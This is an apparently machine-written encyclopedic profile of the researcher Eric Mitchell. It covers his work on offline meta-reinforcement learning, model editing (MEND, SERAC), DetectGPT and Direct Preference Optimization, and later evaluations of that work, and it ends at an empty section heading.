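# Eric Mitchell: Stanford research on language models and work at OpenAI

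## Education, early research and the Stanford doctorate

Eric Mitchell is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He received a PhD in computer science from Stanford University in June 2024, and most of his published work dates from his years there. It examines how developers can get a large language model to follow instructions and stay factual after the first stage of its training, and how they can update it when facts change. His best-known contribution is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between answers, which he published in 2023 as one of three equal first authors. Before that he worked mainly on model editing, or changing a trained model's answer on one matter without affecting unrelated answers.

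### The basic concepts

A pre-trained language model is a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a very large amount of text. The text can run to trillions of words, and nobody has to label it, because the next word is itself the right answer. A network that predicts well has absorbed a good deal of information about the world, but it is not yet an assistant. In his dissertation, *From Pre-trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems*, Mitchell (2024) compared pre-training to building an engine, which a car needs along with a transmission, power steering and seatbelts. He also gave the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to recognize the misconception without repeating it in half of its answers.

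Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a simple task such as sorting texts into categories, a few hundred examples can be enough. Post-training is the broader term for all the training after pre-training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. When Mitchell wrote his dissertation, post-training took relatively little computing power, but he credited it with most of the success of widely used AI systems.

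One common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts it to produce answers that score well, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF works, but developers have to train several models and generate text throughout the reinforcement learning stage, which can be unstable. DPO was an attempt to reach the same goal with a simpler process.

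Mitchell's early Stanford work relied on meta-learning, which trains a system so that a later learning step works as intended, such as learning a new task from a few examples. He later applied this idea to language models.

### Princeton and Samsung

Mitchell earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Princeton University, where the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung advised his senior thesis. According to his profile from Knight-Hennessy Scholars, the Stanford scholarship program that later funded him, he won Princeton's Outstanding Computer Science Senior Thesis Prize. He also interned as a software engineer at Google and at Inmar, a technology company.

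He worked on images of brain tissue at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute. To map the wiring of a brain, researchers cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and stack the pictures into a three-dimensional volume. The slices stretch, crack and fold along the way, so software has to align the pictures first. In *Siamese Encoding and Alignment by Multiscale Learning with Self-Supervision*, Mitchell, Keselj and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to align pairs of pictures. It converts both pictures into features at several resolutions, estimates a rough shift at the coarsest one and then corrects the estimate at each finer one. The network learns without examples of correct alignments, by minimizing the difference that remains between the two pictures after alignment, plus a penalty for uneven distortions. The team switched off this penalty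 at cracks.

On slices of mouse visual cortex that had been only roughly aligned, the network raised the average correlation between neighboring slices from 0.224 to 0.545. An older software package, with people correcting its errors by hand, reached 0.528 but did better on the hardest regions. Mitchell and his colleagues first submitted the paper in 2018 and acknowledged in a footnote that other groups had since published many of its general ideas.

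Mitchell was also a research engineer at Samsung Research America, where he worked on machine learning for controlling household robots safely. His co-authors there included Daniel Lee and Volkan Isler of the Samsung AI Center in New York. The work covered moving objects without grasping them, exploration in reinforcement learning, and choosing camera positions to reconstruct an object, according to his publication list in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Eric Mitchell*).

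The Samsung paper most clearly related to his later research was about three-dimensional shapes. Most earlier systems compressed a picture of an object into a short code, which a large network with fixed weights turned into a shape. In *Higher-Order Function Networks for Learning Composable 3D Object Representations*, Mitchell, Engin and colleagues (2019) instead used one network to generate all the parameters of a second, very small network from a single photograph. The second network moves points from a sphere onto the object's surface. Feeding in more points gives a more detailed shape.

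The smallest version of the second network had 7,171 parameters. Its average error on a standard collection of shapes was 1.269, compared with 1.242 for DeepSDF, a leading design with about 1.6 million parameters. The smaller count excludes the network that generates the weights from the photograph, so the saving is smaller than it appears. Two years later, Mitchell's first method for editing language models also used small networks to compute changes to another network's weights.

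### Offline meta-reinforcement learning

Mitchell entered Stanford in 2019 as a Knight-Hennessy Scholar. The program's profile describes him as committed to developing AI responsibly, both to address economic inequality and to deepen "our understanding of the human experience." His advisers were Chelsea Finn, who researches robotics and meta-learning, and Christopher Manning, who specializes in natural language processing.

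His first large project there combined meta-learning with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them, which usually takes a lot of practice. Meta-learning trains the system on many related tasks first, which can shorten the practice for each new task, but existing methods needed millions of live interactions during that first stage. With a robot, live practice can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2020) proposed using only recorded data for the first stage. The system learns from fixed logs of several tasks and then adapts to a new task from a small log of fewer than five attempts. They compared this to pre-training a model on a large body of data and fine-tuning it on a little more, which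 is how language models are trained.

Their algorithm, MACAW, combines two older ones. The first is model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn had helped to develop. It searches for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a single training step,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

already gives good results on a new task. Here $L$ is the error on that task and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The algorithm measures the error at $\theta'$ on separate data and then moves the starting point $\theta$ to reduce it. The second ingredient, advantage-weighted regression, amounts to selective imitation. The system copies the recorded actions, but it gives each one the weight

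$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V}{T}\right),$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V$ is the reward the system expected from that situation, and $T$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Actions that turned out better than expected count for more.

Simply combining the two gave poor results. Mitchell and colleagues traced the problem to the training step, from which one cannot recover both what the recorded action was and how good it was. With random or low-quality logs, that information is often the only clue to what the new task rewards. They therefore added a second output to the network, used only while the system adapts, which predicts how much better than expected each action was. One training step can normally make only a very simple change, known as a rank-one change, to a layer's table of weights, so they also redesigned the layers to allow richer changes. Mitchell later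 took advantage of the rank-one property to make editing very large language models practical, because a small network can process such a simple change with little computation.

The tests used simulated walking and running robots. Across four sets of tasks, MACAW was the only method that consistently beat plain imitation. On one set, where a simulated cheetah must run at different speeds, MACAW scored −121.6 after adapting from a small log, while an offline version of PEARL, a leading method of the time, scored −273.6 (higher is better). After 20,000 steps of live practice, MACAW had improved to −60.5 and PEARL had fallen to −297.1. The comparison somewhat favors MACAW, since PEARL's designers did not build it for purely recorded data. On tasks where the robot's physical properties varied, MACAW's score fell from 324.9 to 296.9 after live practice. The method also does not learn how to explore,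 so it depends on the quality of the logs it receives.

### The move to language models

In his dissertation's acknowledgments, Mitchell thanked Finn for advising a language-focused PhD even though he had sent her a "fully robotics-focused" application. He also thanked Manning for accepting him with little or no experience in language research. Seung and Finn had both steered him toward Manning's group.

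The change is visible in his papers from 2021. One, written with Finn and Manning, examined the difficulties of using meta-learning to teach networks to combine familiar parts in new ways. In another, led by Suraj Nair, robots learned to follow instructions in ordinary language from recorded data and crowd workers' descriptions. His first paper on model editing appeared in October 2021, and dblp lists no robotics papers by him after that. On 8 March 2022 he gave the final lecture of CS 224n, a Stanford course on language processing, with slides titled *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*.

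In a short biography from his fourth year, on the conference-video site Underline (*Eric Mitchell*), he wrote that he wanted to make the knowledge in neural networks "more reusable and updatable in an ever-changing world." In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), he gave the practical reason that retraining a large model every time something changes costs too much. During the PhD, he interned at DeepMind in London for a summer.

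The bibliography lists about 30 works, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Finn co-authored 19 of them and Manning 12. The table below covers five other frequent or important collaborators. Their current positions come from the *Lab Members* page of Finn's laboratory, IRIS Lab, as of June 2026.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Main subjects | Position on the lab's page |
|---|---|---|---|
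| Archit Sharma | 8 | Preference training, AI feedback, calibration | Google DeepMind |
| Rafael Rafailov | 5 | Offline meta-reinforcement learning, preference training | Thinking Machines |
| Antoine Bosselut | 3 | Model editing, reasoning | Not listed |
| Katherine Tian | 2 | Calibration, factual accuracy | Not listed |
| Charles Lin | 2 | Model editing | Medra |

Some of these collaborations continued after the PhD. The ML Anthology bibliography *Mitchell, Eric* lists a 2026 conference paper with Sharma and Finn on tailoring a model's answers to individual users.

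### The 2024 talks and the dissertation

In his last months as a student, Mitchell gave a talk called "Making Language Models Useful" at Princeton on 29 February 2024 and at MIT on 13 March. The nearly identical abstracts, in Princeton University's *Making Language Models Useful* (2024) and MIT EECS's *Making Language Models Useful*, set out three aims. Controllability means that a model follows instructions in the way people want. For this aim Mitchell presented DPO, which had recently been a runner-up for the outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference. Factuality means that a model's statements are true, which remains difficult even for models that follow instructions well. Updatability means that developers can change individual answers or behaviors that are outdated or otherwise cause problems.

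He closed with three topics for future work: unsupervised continual learning, which would let a model keep absorbing new information without people labeling it; scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people find hard to check; and robust reasoning, which stays reliable across different problems.

Mitchell's dissertation, completed in June 2024, has the same three aims. In *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students' Dissertations*, Manning lists it as the 31st by one of his students. It brings together six papers in five technical chapters. The first presents DPO. The second shows how to fine-tune a small model and add the resulting change in behavior to the output of a much larger one, so that developers don't have to fine-tune the large model.

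The next two chapters cover factual accuracy, which Mitchell treated separately from human preferences because people who compare answers often choose the more eloquent one over the more accurate one. A model trained on their choices may therefore become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. His alternative relied on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a pre-trained model is well calibrated, its confidence can help identify which of its statements are true. One method uses a model's confident answers to correct its less certain answers to related questions. The other breaks a long answer into separate claims, scores each one, and trains the model to write answers with better scores.

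The fifth technical chapter covers model editing, both by changing a model's parameters and by storing corrections in an outside memory. The six papers do not include DetectGPT, his 2023 method for detecting machine-written text, or the earlier work on robots.

Mitchell called his own model-editing techniques "relatively crude," because a model that has taken in a new fact often fails to work out what follows from it. He thought models might need to combine what they had learned in pre-training with some form of search before they could discover new knowledge. He also expected people to have more trouble checking AI systems as the systems took on harder tasks. He wrote that oversight would have to keep up, and suggested that it might come from closer analysis of the feedback developers use in training, study of a model's inner workings, adversarial testing before release, monitoring afterwards,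 and new governance structures to decide what goals a system should serve.

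## Editing facts in a trained model and detecting machine-written text

A language model learns facts from text collected up to a certain date, and some of those facts later stop being true. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model trained in 2019 might still name Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her. Model editing aims to correct just that answer.

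A successful edit has to pass three tests. The model must give the new answer to the question in the edit, which researchers call reliability. It must also give that answer to rewordings of the question, such as "Who is the UK PM?" (generality). Its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for, must stay the same (locality).

The obvious way to correct a fact is to fine-tune the model on the new answer until it gives that answer, but with only one example the model tends to overfit. It learns the exact wording of the question, misses some rewordings, and may change its answers to other questions. Mixing in the original training data can protect those other answers, but it requires permanent access to that data and more computing power. Even then, the edits in Mitchell's experiments carried over poorly to rewordings.

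### MEND

Mitchell's first editing method, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), modifies the fine-tuning update before applying it to the model. Fine-tuning uses the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change with each of its weights. MEND passes this gradient through small "editor networks" trained by meta-learning to turn it into a better update.

The difficulty is size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights, and its gradient has just as many entries. Even the simplest linear editor network that read all of them and produced a rank-one update would need about 137 billion parameters, far more than the models Mitchell wanted to edit. But for a single token, the gradient of a linear layer is always the outer product of two vectors:

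$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, u^\top$$

Here $u$ holds the numbers that enter the layer, and $\delta$ shows how the error would change with each of the layer's outputs. Every entry in the table is the product of one number from $\delta$ and one from $u$, so the 8,192 numbers in the two vectors are enough to compute all 16.8 million entries.

An edit then takes three steps:

1. The software runs the model on the question and the new answer, and computes $u$ and $\delta$ for each token in each layer it will edit.
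2. An editor network takes in $u$ and $\delta$ and produces two new vectors of the same sizes, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
3. The software multiplies the new vectors together, adds up the results for all the tokens, and subtracts the total from the layer's weights. For one token, the new weights are $W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND also learns.

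To train the editor networks, Mitchell and his colleagues used a dataset of sample edits and minimized

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = 0.1\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{loc}}.$$

The first term, $L_{\text{edit}}$, is low when the edited model gives the new answer to a rewording of the question. The second, $L_{\text{loc}}$, measures how far the edit moves the model's predictions on an unrelated input. Training changes only the editor networks, so the original model stays the same until someone makes an edit. The networks start out passing the gradient through unchanged, so training begins with ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. When the team removed this starting point in a test on a small model, the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

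The table shows the share of successful edits on four larger models, counting both the original inputs and variations on them. The T5 models answered questions, while the GPT models had the more artificial task of continuing a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens. KnowledgeEditor was an earlier method that also used a trained network to adjust the gradient.

| Model | Parameters | MEND | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a locality penalty | KnowledgeEditor |
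|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

MEND did best on all four models, but on the largest its lead over plain fine-tuning was only two points. A competing method, Editable Neural Networks (ENN), needed too much memory to run on models this large. On a much smaller model, ENN beat MEND by 0.93 to 0.86.

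MEND was also fast. Training the editor networks took less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced a rival method called MEMIT, reported that MEND made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in about 98 seconds, while another rival, ROME, took more than 12 hours.

Some weaknesses were visible from the start. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected one model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model also gave the new president's name when asked for the vice president. They thought the unrelated questions in training had been too easy to teach the editor which answers an edit should leave unchanged. The success rate also fell as they made more edits at once, from 0.98 for one edit to 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125, although ENN's rate for 125 was only 0.11. They had not tested whether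 an edited model could work out what followed from a new fact, for example that Boris Johnson was no longer a private citizen.

### SERAC

Mitchell's second method does not change the model's weights. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that a gradient contains too little information about which other questions an edit should affect. Their system, SERAC, stores each edit as text in a memory and adds two small networks. One, the scope classifier, estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, the other, the "counterfactual model", answers in place of the original model.

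Suppose the memory holds two edits, one naming Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and one giving Messi's new club, and a user asks, "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" The classifier compares the question with each edit and might return probabilities of 0.93 and 0.02. Because the higher probability is at least 0.5, SERAC passes the question and the Johnson edit to the counterfactual model, which should answer "the UK." If the user asked about the tallest mountain in Africa instead, neither edit would reach 0.5, and the original model would answer as usual.

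The answer to the question about Johnson differs from the answer in the edit, so a system that only looked up the stored answer would get it wrong. To test such cases, Mitchell and his colleagues created a harder set of questions, along with a fact-checking task and a dialogue task. In the dialogue task, an edit is a description of the desired behavior, such as having a negative opinion of bananas. The table gives the success rates after ten simultaneous edits, or five in the dialogue task. "Retrieve and prompt" uses SERAC's classifier to find the right edit but gives it to the original model to read.

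| Task | SERAC | Simple lookup | MEND | ENN | Fine-tuning | Retrieve and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 0.986 | 0.944 | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.572 | 0.487 |
| Harder questions | 0.913 | 0.515 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.321 | 0.278 |
| Fact-checking | 0.877 | 0.565 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.601 | 0.627 |
| Opinions in dialogue | 0.991 | n/a | 0.494 | 0.502 | n/a | 0.506 |

On the harder questions, MEND changed about 26% of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with about 3% for SERAC. With 75 edits at once, SERAC hardly got worse, while MEND and ENN almost completely failed. The original models had at most 770 million parameters, which is small by later standards.

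SERAC leaves the original model unchanged, so developers can train it once and attach it to several models. It worked about equally well on T5 models of different sizes. Most of its errors came from the classifier, which had trouble with closely related statements. It is hard, for instance, to preserve the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths when compressing sentences into short codes. SERAC also needs a set of example edits for training, and its memory grows with each edit. Each edit takes only about 3 kilobytes, but Mitchell and his colleagues suggested periodically training a copy of the model to incorporate the stored edits and then emptying the memory.

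### How model editing has held up

Later researchers found that many tests of model editing had been too generous. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified two main causes. The first is the usual practice of teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only whether it predicts each next word. In real use an early mistake would lead to others, but teacher forcing prevents this. The second is that evaluators cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, but a test that stops after three words would count this as a perfect answer.

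Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model grade the answers. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, compared with about 96% in the earlier style of testing. MEND fell from 94.2% to 33.3%. A version of fine-tuning reached 61.1%, putting it ahead of MEND and reversing their ranking in Mitchell's 2021 paper.

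They then made 1,000 edits in a row, which is closer to how a company would maintain a model. MEND scored zero, even on the generous test, and most other methods came close to zero in realistic testing. Fine-tuning still got 53.1% of the edits right, but it scored only 0.072 out of 1 for preserving unrelated answers. Mitchell had designed MEND to make one edit or a batch of edits to an unchanged model, not a long sequence of them.

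Developers of newer editing methods have replied that long sequences of edits are a solvable engineering problem. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that some popular methods overfit to each new fact and make the edited weights grow disproportionately. By stopping each edit earlier and limiting this growth, they made 10,000 consecutive edits without hurting performance on other tasks. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation to flawed implementations and describes a corrected version that outperformed specialized editors and handled 100,000 edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) performed stably through 2 million edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) improved on UltraEdit's results in a test with 500,000.

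These numbers are impressive, but they depend on the test. *UltraEdit* omits the stricter kind of test, with a language model as judge, at 2 million edits because of the cost. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured UltraEdit's success at 89.9% with teacher forcing and 58.5% without it. They also gave edited models a multiple-choice question with both the old and new answers. The models often chose the old answer, even when they had produced the new one in free writing. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance."

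A simpler test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave an even worse result. The paper examined nine methods that first locate where a model seems to store a fact and then change the weights there. After an edit making English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. The edits seemed to link a name to a word regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu and colleagues did not test MEND or SERAC, though they criticized MEND's approach for generalizing poorly to new facts and SERAC's for needing ever more storage.

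The problem of logical consequences, which Mitchell raised in 2021, also remains. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tested MEND on a small Llama model. When the answer to a question appeared word for word in the edit, MEND raised accuracy from 11.6% to 64.5%. When the model had to combine the new fact with something else it knew, accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 9.2% for the unedited model. They then kept MEND's design but trained the editor networks on questions about the consequences of a fact, instead of the rewordings Mitchell had used. This raised accuracy on the harder questions to 22.4%. Some of the remaining failures are weak evidence about editing, because many of the questions involved obscure people or places that the model knew nothing about. On a new dataset about well-known subjects, the improved method reached 64.0% on familiar types of questions but only 17.7% when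 both the subjects and the relationships were new.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, without editing the model, also scored 22.4% on the first dataset. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) also suggests that prompting is a strong alternative, especially for questions that require several reasoning steps. The retrieve-and-prompt method, which did very badly in Mitchell's 2022 experiments, is now a serious competitor to model editing. These results support SERAC's idea of storing new facts outside the model and retrieving them when needed, although the *PropMEND* comparison did not include SERAC.

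Editing is also difficult in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a model and found that it often returned to the outdated fact while reasoning. After 100 edits in a row, most methods that change weights had reduced its accuracy on reasoning tests to nearly zero. AlphaEdit, a newer method, reduced it less.

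It is also unclear what a correct edit would be. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) compares editing to belief revision, the problem of how to change one's other beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have not settled this problem after decades of work, and without an answer, it is hard to say how far the effects of an edit should spread. Yang and colleagues still consider editing a model's weights worth pursuing despite their results, but the evidence so far supports it mainly for small numbers of simple corrections.

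### DetectGPT

Mitchell's next well-known method detects text written by a language model. ChatGPT had come out about two months earlier, and teachers and editors wanted to know whether a person had written what they were reading. Existing detectors were often separate networks trained on human and machine writing, and tended to work poorly on unfamiliar topics or new models. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that needed no such training.

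A language model assigns a probability to any passage, usually expressed as a logarithm. Text that the model wrote itself tends to sit near a local peak of this log-probability, so small changes in wording make the passage less likely. A person's choice of words has no such relationship to the model, and a small change may make the passage either more or less likely. DetectGPT measures the difference:

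$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $p$ is the probability assigned by the model that may have written it, and each $\tilde x$ is a slightly rewritten version. T5, another language model, makes these versions by filling in short gaps that cover about 15% of the words. A large $d$ suggests that a machine wrote the passage.

Suppose a machine-written passage and a human-written one both have a log-probability of −100, so log-probability alone can't distinguish them. Four rewrites of the machine-written passage score −108, −111, −109 and −112. Their average is −110, so $d = 10$. Four rewrites of the human-written passage score −97, −104, −101 and −100. Their average is −100.5, so $d = 0.5$. DetectGPT also divides $d$ by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, which gives about 5.5 for the machine-written passage and 0.2 for the human-written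 one.

Mitchell and his colleagues tested whether DetectGPT could tell human-written news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and short stories from versions that five language models had written from the same opening words. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written passage above a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five models, DetectGPT scored 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. It was the most accurate such method in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and type of text, although its average lead on stories was only about 0.01.

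DetectGPT did less well against trained detectors on material familiar to them. On news articles from the much larger GPT-3, a trained detector scored 0.92 and DetectGPT 0.84. On answers to medical questions, DetectGPT scored 0.84 and the trained detector 0.71. The trained detectors failed altogether on German text.

DetectGPT works best with access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not provide. Its accuracy dropped when Mitchell and colleagues used a different model's probabilities. Accuracy also declined as they replaced more of the machine's words, though the AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. Checking one passage can require producing and scoring 100 rewrites. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) also looks for a local peak, but it compares alternative words at each position instead of scoring whole rewritten passages.

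Mitchell soon helped show that the wider approach was fragile. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found that a model's developers can train it to evade detectors, and advised against continuing to rely on detectors.

### How reliable detection is now

Detectors have improved much since then, at least on text that is entirely human or entirely machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose language models can now match specially trained detectors. These models mistook almost none of 9,687 human documents for AI writing, which matters because a false accusation can seriously harm a student or an author. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found similarly low false-alarm rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and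 Pangram, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed.

Text that a person and a machine have both worked on is much harder to judge. In the admissions study, false alarms became far more common when the researchers counted the label "mixed" as a sign of AI use. Definitions of AI-edited text also vary. Some benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI-edited, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram requires more extensive editing. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that commercial detectors also became less accurate when software had paraphrased the AI's text.

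Detectors with low average error rates may also misclassify some groups of writers more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises this concern about autistic people, although its experiment used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for a much older model. It notes that many universities now warn their staff against automated detectors, while a 2024 survey found that two thirds of American teachers used them regularly.

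## Training on human preferences and for factual accuracy

Mitchell's best-known paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), appeared in May 2023, about four months after DetectGPT. It showed that developers can skip RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning and train the language model directly on preference pairs, which record people's choices between two answers.

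### How DPO works

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a prompt $x$, a language model $\pi$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the answer has a reward $r(x,y)$. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

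This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best model's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. MACAW, Mitchell's earlier robotics method, weighted recorded actions in a similar way. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula is hard to use directly because computing $Z(x)$ would require an impractical sum over every possible answer to the prompt.

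The trick is to solve the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward now depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the reference model is, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model." The reward also includes $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for any two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels.

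What remains is the DPO loss for one preference pair. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and let $h(y)$ be the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which shows how much more or less likely that model is than the reference model to give answer $y$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. A log-ratio of +2 means the model now gives that answer about 7.4 times as much probability as the reference model does. The model's implied probability that people prefer the first answer is σ(0.3), or about 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the two log-ratios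 were swapped, the loss would be 0.854.

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence. Without this weighting, the language model can break down. Training needs no separate reward model or newly generated text, and the loss takes only a few lines of code.

Rafailov and his co-authors also proved that this shortcut does not meaningfully restrict the rewards a model can represent. Reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model, and DPO can represent one function from every such group. But the proof does not guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find the ideal solution.

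### The three experiments

In the first experiment, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier chose the preferred answers, so the team knew the true reward and could measure how much each method achieved at a given distance from the reference model. Over 22 training runs, they compared DPO with several simpler methods and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

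In the second experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best setting for randomness. PPO's results got much worse as randomness increased, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, which were not used in either model's preference training, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

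Using GPT-4 as a judge could have skewed these results, so the team also asked people to compare the summaries. The human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other (65%).

The third experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only practical method that improved on the preferred answers. It did as well as or better than generating 128 answers and picking the best with a reward model, which takes far too much computation for everyday use. The comparison with reinforcement learning was weaker in this experiment because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform an untuned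 model. They used the 128-answer method as a rough substitute for PPO.

### Authorship and award

Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Mitchell are equal first authors, listed in that order because the more junior authors come first, according to a footnote. According to the paper's contributions statement, Rafailov derived the DPO objective and proved its theoretical properties. Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to PPO, organized much of the project, and led the training and evaluation for the sentiment and summary experiments.

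Mitchell wrote the first implementation of direct preference optimization (DPO) and ran the first experiments with it. He trained the large summary and dialogue models, set up the GPT-4 evaluations and ran the human study. He also wrote the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and most of the experiments section. He took part in the early discussions that led to the method, but the paper's contribution statement does not list the derivation as his work.

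The paper was one of two runners-up for outstanding paper in the main track at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference that received 13,300 submissions that year, though some accounts describe it as an award winner. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) reported the runner-up result in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*. NeurIPS's *Test of Time Award* page, which lists that year's prizes, and Mitchell's biography for his MIT talk also describe the paper as a runner-up.

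### Use in open models

DPO came out when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on several of the open models that later used DPO, recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that most open models at the time had only learned to imitate good answers. He says it took until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings, and credits two models from that period, Zephyr and Tülu 2, with opening up post-training research.

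A sample in *Zephyr* (2023) shows how DPO could change a model's style. Before DPO, the model responded to a request to "roast" the user by joking about their music and cooking. After DPO, it offered "constructive criticism" about creativity and communication skills, which was more polite but not quite what the user had asked for.

Developers of open models also replaced most of the human judgments with AI judgments, which made preference data much cheaper. For Tülu 3, a later open model, 22 strong models generated answers, which GPT-4o judged. Mitchell's MIT biography says that leading proprietary models also used DPO, without naming any.

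### Objections and replies

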